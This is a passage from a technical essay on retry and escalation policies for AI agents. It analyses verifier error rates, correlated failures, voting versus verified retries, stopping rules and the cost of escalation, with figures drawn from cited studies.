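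An operator can measure the recovery rate directly from any benchmark that records results for each task, by counting how many of A's failed tasks B solved. Kim and colleagues note that leaderboards often have these records, because many models answer the same questions.

### Voting and retrying use correlation differently

Much of this evidence comes from majority voting and applies only partly to retries. In a vote, the other models can outvote a correct answer. A system that retries calls the second model only after the first has failed, so the second model's mistakes on tasks that the first solves don't affect the result.

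If attempts from a state fail independently with probability φ, a majority vote of three fails with probability 3φ² − 2φ³, which is higher than φ whenever φ is above one half. Retrying up to twice with a perfect verifier fails only if all three attempts fail, which has probability φ³ and is always less likely than a single failure. For example, if each attempt succeeds 40% of the time, voting lowers the success rate to 35%, while retrying raises it to 78%. Voting therefore lowers the success rate in the hardest states, where retries are most needed.

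The two repetitions of the missile experiment show the difference on the same programs. The table gives average failures per million tests.

| Programs | One program | Second program if the first fails | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 by students | 702 | 13 | 37 |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 by agents | 387 | about 57 | 131 |

The third column assumes a perfect verifier, and the 57 is an estimate based on the 18 programs that shared 419 failures. In both experiments, two programs with a verifier fail less than half as often as three programs that vote. Voting still helps on average, but for the agents' programs much of the gain comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The typical program and the typical group of three both had no failures.

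For the same reason, retries could still help even though voting didn't in the study by Nogueira and colleagues. No group of programs beat the best single model. GPT-OSS was fully correct 98% of the time on its own and 97% in votes with GPT-4.1-mini. If GPT-4.1-mini had instead been used only after a perfect verifier rejected a GPT-OSS program, the combined accuracy could not have fallen below 98%.

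The two approaches also differ in theory. *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1990) compares designs that tolerate one fault. A recovery block, which retries with an alternative program, needs two versions and an acceptance test, while voting needs three versions. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to assign methods to versions for certain systems in which one working version is enough, as with a verified retry. For a majority of three, they found no comparably simple rule free of conditions that nobody can check in practice.

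Retrying with a different model has no advantage if there is no way to recognise the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of fifteen models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of all fifteen was right on only 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the other fourteen could have recovered 83% of the best model's failures. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which are common when this many models take a multiple-choice test. Legal questions also have no test suite, so a system that tried the models one after another could not have detected a correct answer and stopped there.

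## How the verifier limits what retries can achieve

Most of the calculations so far are for a verifier that makes no mistakes. Real verifiers sometimes accept wrong results (false accepts) and reject correct ones (false rejects). A false reject usually only leads to another attempt, whereas a false accept ends the retries with a wrong result.

### The accuracy of accepted results

Suppose the verifier accepts a correct result with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt from a state with latent success rate θ is correct and accepted with probability θt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − θ)f. The system retries until the verifier accepts something, so the accepted result is correct with probability

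θt / (θt + (1 − θ)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression, so more retries don't make accepted results more accurate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that the chance of ending with a correct result within N attempts is this ratio multiplied by

1 − (1 − θt − (1 − θ)f)^N.

With t = 1 and f = 0.1, 99% of accepted results are correct at θ = 0.9 and 53% are correct at θ = 0.1. The table shows how runs end with this verifier, assuming its verdicts on separate attempts are independent.

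| Latent success rate θ | Attempts allowed | Ends with a correct result | Ends with a false accept | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 46% | 42% | 12% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 65% | 35% |

When θ is 0, a perfect verifier would reject all ten attempts, and the operator would know that the step had failed. With this verifier, the agent usually continues with a wrong result that nobody has noticed.

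The verifier also reduces what a single retry can recover. The first attempt has to be wrong and rejected, and the second has to be correct and accepted. If t and f are the same in every state, the first retry therefore fixes a share

t(1 − f) · s(1 − ρ)

of first-attempt failures. At s = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, a verifier with t = 1 and f = 0.1 lowers this from 45% to 40.5%. A system that reacts only to visible errors does much worse. In the Thinkingbox runs, 67% of failed attempts showed no such error, so this system would recover only a third as many failures as one with a perfect verifier, assuming that visible failures are no easier to fix.

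False accepts accumulate over a long task. If the steps' success rates follow Beta(0.9, 0.1), unlimited retries with a perfect verifier complete the fifty-step chain every time. If the verifier instead accepts wrong results at a rate of f = 0.01, all fifty accepted results are correct 74% of the time. At f = 0.1, this falls to 23%.

A result that the verifier accepts after many rejections is also less likely to be correct than one it accepts at once, because the rejections suggest a hard state. For the same beta distribution and f = 0.1, a result accepted on the first attempt is correct 99% of the time. The rate falls to 89% on the second attempt, 69% on the fifth and 50% on the tenth. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical reasoning. When human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted, they found a larger share of wrong answers on problems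 that had needed more attempts. Models used as judges underestimated the number of errors.

### Repeated errors can be safer than varied ones

The 65% in the table holds only if each wrong attempt has a new chance of passing. If the agent keeps submitting the same mistake to a test suite that always gives the same verdict on the same program, the suite either catches it every time or misses it every time. The probability of a false accept then stays at 10% however many times the agent retries. If the agent makes four different mistakes, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, the probability rises to 34%.

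This changes the result for hard states that are not hopeless. Suppose the billing agent makes the same rounding mistake nine times out of ten and otherwise succeeds. Nine out of ten test suites catch that mistake, so the agent retries until it submits a correct program. The tenth suite misses it, and the program it accepts is correct only 10% of the time. The average across suites is 91%, compared with 53% if the verdicts were independent. The formula still holds for each test suite separately, with f equal to either 0 or 1, but using the average f of 0.1 gives the wrong answer.

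Rewording the prompt or switching models gives the agent new ways to succeed, but it can also produce a wrong program that imperfect tests don't catch. With weak tests and a very low θ, the added risk can outweigh the benefit.

### Weak models and limited tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false accepts set a limit that no amount of retrying can overcome. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with human-written tests, which other researchers had extended with many more tests. They treated the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the truth, so a false accept was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. They used at least 200 programs per model and task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

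One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen wrote a program that picked out the right numbers but also cut off their decimals. The program passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, these accepted programs were less accurate than GPT-4o's single attempts, so those models can't match GPT-4o by retrying against these tests, even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of accepted programs were wrong.

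The researchers then asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct accepted program a value of 1, a false accept a negative value and no accepted program a value of 0. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the HumanEval attempts. When the penalty for a false accept was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested, even though attempts carried no penalty. When the penalty was large enough, the best number was zero.

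A simple model in the paper explains why. It divides tasks into easy and hard ones. Llama 3.1 8B solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard tasks 13% of the time. At first, 42% of tasks are hard. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows what these values imply for each attempt if the verifier has rejected all earlier ones.

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted |
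|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a false accept does as much harm as a correct program does good, a second attempt is worthwhile but a third is not. If the harm is four times the good, only the first attempt is worthwhile, and if it is a little over five times the good, no attempt is worthwhile.

The limit follows from the formula and applies to any verifier with false accepts. The finding that the best number of attempts is small is less general, because it comes from short functions and models no stronger than GPT-4o and depends on how much harm a bug causes. The best number was much higher for some models than for others, especially when false accepts did little harm, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. They removed tasks where a program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so their verifier had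 no false rejects. They also didn't try to make the attempts more varied.

### Stronger models get more of their mistakes past the tests

Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and reports a trend that seems to contradict this one. Among wrong programs, 1.5% of those written by the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the original HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

Iyengar's figure is f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model writes a correct program 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Then about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is correct only 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. The tests miss a larger share of the strong model's mistakes, probably because those mistakes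 are subtler, but the strong model makes far fewer of them.

An operator therefore can't measure f with one model and assume it holds for another. Retrying with a stronger model after a failure makes a correct result more likely, but if the stronger model's result is also wrong, the tests are less likely to catch the error.

Iyengar found the same ordering on competitive programming problems after running about 80,000 programs. For verifiers that give a score, recalibration removed the effect. At a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. That number fell to nine when the passing score was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A test suite that only passes or fails a program can't be recalibrated this way because it has no passing score to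 adjust.

All of this evidence comes from existing samples by older models. It doesn't show how often verifiers accept wrong work from the strongest current agents.

### Tests and checkers that models write

Agents often have to write their own tests. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote programs to check solutions to 222 tasks that involved calling tools, changing records or repairing code. Each model received the task's instructions and environment but no solution. The researchers then ran its program on hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

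GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, and its checkers accepted 67% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones. Every model was better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Averaged over models, the checkers accepted 79% of valid solutions on tool-calling tasks, but only 40% on code repair and 28% on tasks that changed records.

In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the checkers rejected every solution they were given, and these produced more than 93% of all false rejects. On those tasks t is 0, so no number of retries can succeed. If a checker instead wrongly rejected each valid solution 33% of the time, independently, a second correct attempt would probably pass. Stroebl and colleagues had considered the possibility that t might be 0 on some tasks but did not know whether this happened in practice.

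In one such case, an agent had to handle a customer's request to close a credit card. Astra's checker had a list of permitted tools that omitted one that only looks up the customer's past disputes. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that tool. Astra had tested the checker on its own solution, but that solution didn't use the missing tool and never passed the complete check. Yin and colleagues found other checkers that had passed the model's own tests because the test solutions relied on the same mistaken assumption as the checker. They selected these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

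Generated unit tests can fail in the same way. According to *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), only 35% to 51% of the tests that one small model wrote for a programming benchmark were valid. If a program has to pass every test, one test with the wrong expected output rejects every correct program. With five tests, each valid with an independent probability of one half, all five are valid only 3% of the time. Stronger models write better tests, but even at 90% validity, ten tests are all valid only 35% of the time.

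Tests that repeat the mistake in the agent's code accept faulty programs and reject correct ones. If the billing agent wrongly rounds each line and then writes a test that expects the resulting total, that program will pass the test and a later one that rounds correctly will fail.

Generated tests can still find bugs that people's tests miss. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model given relevant project context wrote tests that detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing tests written by people detected 17%. The comparison probably favors the model, since bugs that survive in a project tend to be ones its tests don't cover.

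An operator can detect the worst checkers by running them on a solution known to be correct. If there is no such solution, a checker that rejects several very different attempts deserves as much suspicion as the agent. A checker can also reject correct answers because of their format. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a common scoring program for school mathematics problems that marks correct answers wrong unless a fixed phrase precedes them. Since those answers are already correct, an instruction about the format would help more than another attempt at the problem.

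False rejects do the most harm when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on an agent repairing real bugs, a judging model checked each patch. With one attempt per bug, using the judge at a medium threshold lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches. The best policy was to use no judge for a single attempt, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one from four attempts on.

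### Asking the same judge again

A judging model samples its verdict, so it may accept a result on one reading and reject it on the next. One possible remedy is to ask several times and take the majority verdict. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested how much information the extra verdicts add. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model rated each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7, under three prompts, for a total of 52,500 ratings.

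On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between two ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, by the same formula as for the effective number of attempts. The researchers calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers, so it isn't simply due to correct answers getting better ratings. Larger models' ratings were not consistently less correlated.

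In their simulation of a majority vote, the judge wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones.

| Correlation between ratings | One rating is right | Majority of ten is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 88.5% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 86.5% |

Repeated judging can make the accepted results less accurate. Each result has its own probability of being accepted by the judge, and a majority vote over many verdicts will almost always accept a result if that probability is above one half. A wrong answer that the judge accepts 70% of the time therefore passes almost every such vote. Iyengar shows that, given enough attempts, extra verdicts lower the accuracy of accepted results exactly when they increase the acceptance rate of wrong results by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

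When eight different models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and of correct ones from 93% to 96%. The share of problems that ended with a correct accepted answer hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. This raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

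The first verdict on MATH-500 was already a poor basis for deciding whether to retry. With t = 0.93 and f = 0.51, accepted answers are 65% accurate at θ = 0.5 and 17% accurate at θ = 0.1. These figures are averages, and f varies between problems, but they show how quickly such a judge would accept a wrong answer and end the retries on a hard problem.

### When the judge shares the agent's mistake

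A model can check its own work by solving the problem again and accepting the first answer if the two agree. At s = 0.9, when the first attempt is wrong, an independent second attempt would also be wrong 10% of the time, but at a retry correlation of 0.5 it is wrong 55% of the time. If the model repeats the same wrong answer whenever it fails twice, the check accepts 55% of wrong answers (f = 0.55). Answers that pass are then 94% accurate, compared with 99% if the second attempt were independent. This kind of check therefore misses the largest share of errors in the states where retries help least.

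A different model can be a better judge even if it is weaker. The model B from the earlier example succeeds 80% of the time and has a correlation of 0.2 with A. When A is wrong, B is also wrong 44% of the time. If B gives the same wrong answer as A in 60% of those cases, as models did on one set of multiple-choice questions, f is about 0.26, and 97% of the answers on which A and B agree are correct. False rejects also increase, because B disagrees with about 17% of A's correct answers.

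Adding more judging models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Bay and Yearick cite a study by Kohli in which nine models had an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, making their nine votes equivalent to about two independent ones.

A judge does better if it has information that the agent lacked. In one condition, Zhang and Martinez tested judges that did not see the reference answer and had to work out the solution themselves. On the harder of two question sets, all seven judges accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. When t equals f, the formula reduces to θ, so the accepted results are no more accurate than a single unchecked attempt. These judges were small, and extended reasoning was turned off wherever the model allowed, so stronger judges would probably do better.

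### Without a verifier, voting returns the most common answer

A system that can't recognise a correct answer can still sample many answers and return the most common one. Bay and Yearick prove that this method has a limit, which they call the modal ceiling. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, so the model's most likely answer eventually wins. Across a benchmark, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the most likely answer is correct, and more samples can't raise that limit.

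Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time (θ = 0.3), one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts include a correct answer 97% of the time, so a system with a perfect verifier would succeed that often. Voting does worse as the model samples more, and with enough samples it almost always returns the common wrong answer. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over ten alternatives at 7% each, θ would still be 0.3, but voting would almost always succeed with enough samples. Voting therefore depends on how the errors are distributed, which neither θ nor the retry correlation captures.

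Bay and Yearick measured the gap on existing samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to every question in a school mathematics set, but voting chose the correct answer for only 87% of them. A much smaller Llama model made 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model answered only 20% of the problems correctly more than half the time, so on more than half of the problems where voting succeeded, the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered.

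Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. Two patches for the same bug rarely match word for word, so a system would have to run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. It could do this in copies of the environment, but it can't vote on emails the agent has already sent.

A system that has a scoring model can instead return the answer with the highest score. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing by one such score gave a correct answer on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for choosing at random among the answers that a judging model accepted. On GPQA, choosing by the same score was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than using a single verdict from a judging model. Developers therefore have to measure how well a score works on their own tasks.

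### Proof checkers, test suites, judging models and people

A proof checker is a program that confirms each step of a formal proof. It produces no false accepts, so f is 0 and the accuracy of accepted proofs is 100% whatever θ is. It may run out of time on a valid proof, but this only reduces the chance of success within k attempts from 1 − (1 − θ)^k to 1 − (1 − θt)^k. The only drawback of extra attempts is then the computation they use. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which a person or a model has to write. If that statement misrepresents the question, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim.

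A test suite checks only a sample of inputs. As *Grading the Graders* (2026) explains for mathematical answers, sampled checks can show that a result is wrong but can't prove that it is right. In a run of 20 problems, all three false accepts occurred because the sample missed the case that would have exposed the error. More tests make such misses less likely but can't rule them out. Still, a failed test often shows what went wrong, which can help the next attempt.

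| Verifier | Main cause of false accepts | Main cause of false rejects | Effect on retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement is wrong | Time runs out | More attempts never lower accuracy |
| Tests written by people | No test covers the error | A test demands one form of a valid answer | Useful while θ is well above f |
| Tests written by the agent | The tests repeat its misreading | An invalid test blocks every solution | Can make success impossible |
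| Judging model | A plausible error convinces it | It disagrees with a correct result | Asking again adds little |
| Person | The error is hard to see | The result looks unfamiliar | Can correct the cause of the failure |

A judging model can assess work that has no tests, such as a summary or a plan. Its f has to be measured against results labelled by people or reliable tests, preferably on tasks the agent has already failed once. An f measured on all tasks can be misleading, because Iyengar found that judges' error rates change with task difficulty.

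People can recognise a misreading that the agent and its tests share, because they may know what the instruction was meant to say. But they are slow, and their own error rate is rarely known. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of models in economic theory, one model criticises another's proofs and a person decides which objections are valid. The paper calls that decision a possible point of failure but does not measure it. A person's greatest advantage over the other verifiers is that they can change the task. If the billing agent's reviewer replies that the program should add the lines first and round once, the next attempt starts from a state with a much higher θ.

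## How many retries to allow before changing approach

Each failed attempt is evidence that the restored state is hard to succeed from. A system can therefore use the number of failures to estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed, and stop or try something else when that chance is too low to justify the resources the attempt would use.

### When another attempt stops being worthwhile

Under the beta distribution, the chance that an attempt succeeds after j failures is α/(α + β + j). For Beta(0.9, 0.1), it falls from 90% to 45%, 30%, 22.5% and 18% over the first four failures. Let V be the value of a success and c the cost of an attempt. Another attempt is worthwhile as long as

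V · α/(α + β + j) ≥ c.

If a success is worth five times as much as an attempt costs, the system should make a fourth attempt but not a fifth. If it is worth ten times as much, the system should make up to nine. If attempts were independent, the chance of success would stay at 90% after each failure, so failures would never be a reason to stop.

Deciding whether to retry requires considering only the next attempt, because a failure never raises the chance that the next clean restart will succeed. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) proves this for any distribution of success rates. If the success rates of the unsolved tasks have mean μ and variance σ², one more failure lowers the mean to μ − σ²/(1 − μ). So if every attempt takes the same resources and one isn't worth making, no later one is either. The proof assumes a reliable verifier, and the best number of attempts is smaller if accepting wrong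 results does harm.

In a long run, the V of a step depends on how many steps remain. In the fifty-step chain with one retry per step and a retry correlation of 0.5, a run that has just completed its first step finishes about 6% of the time. Completing the last step is therefore worth about 16 times as much as completing the first, even before subtracting the cost of the remaining steps. An agent should be more willing to retry near the end of a run than at the start.

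Huang worked out the cost of extra attempts from four recorded runs of OpenHands with GPT-5 on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Average cost per completed task | Cost per task added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

If a completed task is worth $5, the operator should allow two attempts. The first retry succeeded about 16% of the time, the second 7% and the third 5%. Retries also cost more than first attempts, at about $0.48 compared with $0.42, because the tasks that fail tend to be more expensive. The average cost makes four attempts look worthwhile only because it combines the cheap early successes with the expensive late ones.

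These figures come from runs that used the benchmark's own tests to decide when to retry. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends labelling such results "oracle-assisted", since a deployed agent doesn't have those tests and needs another way to detect a failure.

Similar rules exist for systems that don't have a pass-or-fail verifier. In *BEACON* (2025), the system scores each answer and samples again only while the expected improvement in the best score outweighs the compute another sample would use. The method in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) stops sampling when enough answers agree, so a mistake the model makes consistently could end sampling early.

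### An escalation example with prices

A system that stops resampling can still try something else. A simple rule is to choose the option with the highest chance of success per dollar, as long as that chance times V is at least the option's price. After each failure, the system has to recalculate every option's chance of success, because a state in which one option fails is more likely to make the others fail too.

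Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 90% of first attempts. In most states, only a slip can cause a failure, but some states have one of four problems. The table gives invented success rates for five responses.

| Problem in the restored state | Share of states | Plain retry | Changed prompt | Deeper rollback | Different model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
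| Ambiguous instruction | 7% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| Damaged checkpoint | 2% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| Too hard for this model | 2% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| Missing information | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

A plain retry costs $0.50, a changed prompt $0.75, a deeper rollback $1, a different model $2, and a few minutes of a person's time $6. The system can't determine which kind of state it is in, but Bayes' rule gives the chance that each option succeeds given the failures so far.

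| Failures so far | Plain retry | Changed prompt | Deeper rollback | Different model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 97% |
| First attempt | 36% | 51% | 53% | 55% | 93% |
| And a plain retry | 17% | 29% | 42% | 42% | 91% |
| And a deeper rollback | 14% | 26% | 21% | 46% | 89% |
| And a changed prompt | 5% | 9% | 13% | 41% | 87% |
| And a different model | 3% | 5% | 11% | 22% | 84% |

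After the first failure, a plain retry has the lowest chance of success but the highest chance per dollar (0.73, compared with 0.68 for a changed prompt). If the retry also fails, the deeper rollback comes next at 0.42 per dollar, followed by the changed prompt, the different model and the person. After two plain failures, the different model's chance of success has fallen from 92% to 42%, before it has even been tried. Its chance rises slightly if the deeper rollback fails, because that failure makes a damaged checkpoint less likely, and the different model seldom recovers from one.

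Out of 10,000 steps, about 160 reach the person and 25 remain unsolved. Everything after the first attempts costs about $2,900. Calling the person right after the first failure would cost about $6,000 and leave about 70 steps unsolved. Making four plain retries before calling the person would cost about $3,900. If a completed step is worth only $5, calling the person is too expensive, and the system should report a failure after the different model fails.

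The exact order depends on the invented numbers, and choosing only one step ahead can miss a slightly better sequence. A real operator also wouldn't know the success rates and would have to estimate them from past failures.

An agent can also escalate without changing models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) examines a policy of making the first attempt at the lowest reasoning effort and, if it fails, retrying once from scratch at the highest. If a low-effort attempt costs c_L and succeeds with probability s_L, and a high-effort attempt costs c_H, the policy costs c_L + (1 − s_L)c_H on average. This is cheaper than starting with high effort only if c_L is less than s_L · c_H. For example, a first attempt at a fifth of the price saves money only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time.

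Under a fixed budget, waiting too long makes a deeper rollback less useful. In the restart tests by Shen and colleagues, models acting as judges restarted runs late, at step 39 on average for GPT-5.5 and step 44 for o3, which left little of the budget for the new run. Restarting every run at step 50 was also too late, while restarting every run at step 10 discarded too many runs that would have succeeded.

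### What the error message adds

An error message can show which problem the state has, which a count of failures can't. Suppose half of an agent's failures are timeouts and the other half are schema errors, where a tool call doesn't have the format the tool requires, for example because a date is missing. A plain retry fixes 85% of the timeouts and 5% of the schema errors, or 45% of all failures. A system that retries only after timeouts gets 94% of those recoveries with half the retries. After a schema error, it should correct the call before retrying.

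| Signal | Likely next step |
|---|---|
| Timeout or lost connection | Check whether the action took effect, wait, and retry |
| Schema error | Correct the arguments; don't resend the same call |
| Failed test that shows the expected result | Pass the result to the next attempt without the failed code |
| Missing file that the task needs | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Missing permission or unclear instruction | Ask a person |

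*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* describes a policy of this kind. It first classifies the failure. If the rest of the state is still trustworthy, it tries small local repairs, such as correcting an argument or using another tool, before making a new plan, switching to a stronger model or involving a person.

A retry after a timeout is safe if the service can recognise a repeated request. Some services do this with an idempotency key, a label the software resends with the retry so that the service won't perform the action twice. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that a small change in wording could make a model use the wrong key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt described a second, irrelevant key as a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the description was "Alternative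 key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time, but it would be safer for ordinary software, rather than the model, to store and resend the key.

The type of error doesn't always show whether the cause is temporary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested an automatic rule that retried after certain Git errors and lost connections. The rule acted in all 102 runs where a faulty test environment would recover after two failed calls, but also in 101 runs where the environment was lost late in the run and no operation worked afterwards. It didn't significantly change the success rate in any condition. A system therefore needs a limit on retries even after a timeout.

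*CodeRescue* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to choose how to respond to a failed attempt, based on the problem, the test verdict and the error output. GPT-5.4 nano made the first attempt at each programming problem. If it failed, the system could have it repair the program, have it start over with a new plan, or send the problem to the larger GPT-5.4.

| Response to every failure | Failures fixed | Average cost | Fixes per dollar |
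|---|---|---|---|
| Repair with error output | 27.5% | $0.0012 | 222 |
| Start over with a new plan | 45.3% | $0.0016 | 285 |
| Use GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | $0.0072 | 95 |

Of the failures, 45% could be fixed only by GPT-5.4 and 28% only by another attempt by the small model. The trained model fixed 72% at about a third of the cost of always using GPT-5.4, and 82% with no cost limit, which was still cheaper. General-purpose models that chose a response without this training did no better than always starting over, so the messages were useful mainly when combined with records of what had worked before.

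The table's success rates are too high for failures in general, because every failure in the analysed sample was fixed by at least one of the three responses. Among all the problems attempted, about 30% were fixed by none of them. Since about half of the problems failed at first, roughly 60% of all failures had no fix among the three. GPT-5.4 would then fix only about 27% of all failures.

### Reset-and-Discard: moving on to another task

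After a failure, an operator with many separate tasks can also switch to a different one. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) call this method Reset-and-Discard in *More Bang for the Buck*.

1. Put all the tasks in a queue.
2. Make one attempt at the first task.
3. If the verifier accepts the result, remove the task. Otherwise, move it to the back of the queue.
4. Continue with the next task until the budget or the queue runs out.

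The system thus works in rounds, with one attempt at each unsolved task per round. The pass@k curve predicts how many tasks it will solve for a given budget. Out of N tasks, it solves on average N · pass@n in n rounds. Each round needs one attempt for every task still unsolved, so the expected total is

N · [1 + (1 − pass@1) + … + (1 − pass@(n − 1))].

With 1,000 tasks and Beta(0.9, 0.1), the first round takes 1,000 attempts and solves 900 tasks. The second takes 100 attempts and solves 45, and the third takes 55 attempts and solves about 17. Dividing the number of solved tasks by the total cost of the attempts gives tasks solved per dollar. Later rounds may cost more per attempt, as they did for OpenHands.

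The method always picks a task with the fewest failures, because each failure lowers a task's chance of success. Meir and colleagues prove that making one attempt at a time is best for any distribution of success rates. Their proof assumes independent attempts at each task, equal costs, and no way to tell in advance which tasks are hard. The result also holds for imperfect verifiers if their false-accept and false-reject rates add up to less than 1.

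The paper compares Reset-and-Discard with a system that keeps attempting one task until it succeeds. If α is at most 1, that system needs an infinite number of attempts per task on average, because a few tasks take so many. For α below 1, the number of tasks it solves grows only as the budget to the power α. Llama 3.1 8B had an α of about 0.34 on HumanEval, so with a large supply of such tasks, ten times the budget would solve only about 2.2 times as many. Reset-and-Discard would solve ten times as many, until the supply of new tasks ran out.

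Meir and colleagues estimated the savings by replaying stored attempts in random order. Llama 3.1 8B solved 64% of HumanEval tasks under Reset-and-Discard and 9% when it persisted, with an average of one attempt per task. To solve 10% of 266 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite, a coding agent needed 182 attempts with Reset-and-Discard instead of 6,448. For targets between 5% and 25% of the reports, the method reduced attempts by a factor of 17 to 36 and cost by a factor of 18 to 38.

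Those factors are so large partly because the comparison system has no retry limit, and few operators would run one that way. With a budget of five attempts per HumanEval task, moving on after every failure solved 88.2% of the tasks, compared with 87.3% when moving on after two failures and 52% after eight. So most of the benefit comes from having a low limit, and one extra retry before moving on does little harm if the budget is large enough to reach every task.

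Reset-and-Discard can't be used when one particular step must succeed before the run can continue. An agent that fails at step 12 of the fifty-step chain can't solve steps 13 to 50 first and come back. It can only retry, change the approach or give up on the run. An operator with many such runs can switch to another one if the software keeps the checkpoint and nothing outside it changes before the agent returns. Switching doesn't help a customer waiting for the blocked run.

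### Estimating α and β from logs

Both the stopping rule and the forecast of tasks solved need values for the agent's own tasks. The simplest method uses the success rate of first attempts, s, and the share of first retries that succeed, r. Since r = s(1 − ρ), the retry correlation is ρ = 1 − r/s. Then

α + β = 1/ρ − 1, and α = s(α + β).

For the OpenHands runs, s = 0.597 and r = 0.16 give an α of about 0.22 and a β of about 0.15. These values predict success rates of 9% and 6% for the next two retries. The recorded rates were 7% and 5%, so the beta distribution somewhat overestimated the success rate on the hardest tasks.

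A better estimate uses every attempt. A task with u successes and v failures contributes the factor

B(α + u, β + v)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. The operator chooses the α and β that make the product over all tasks as large as possible. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits these parameters separately for each model and then updates them to Beta(α + u, β + v) for a task with known results.

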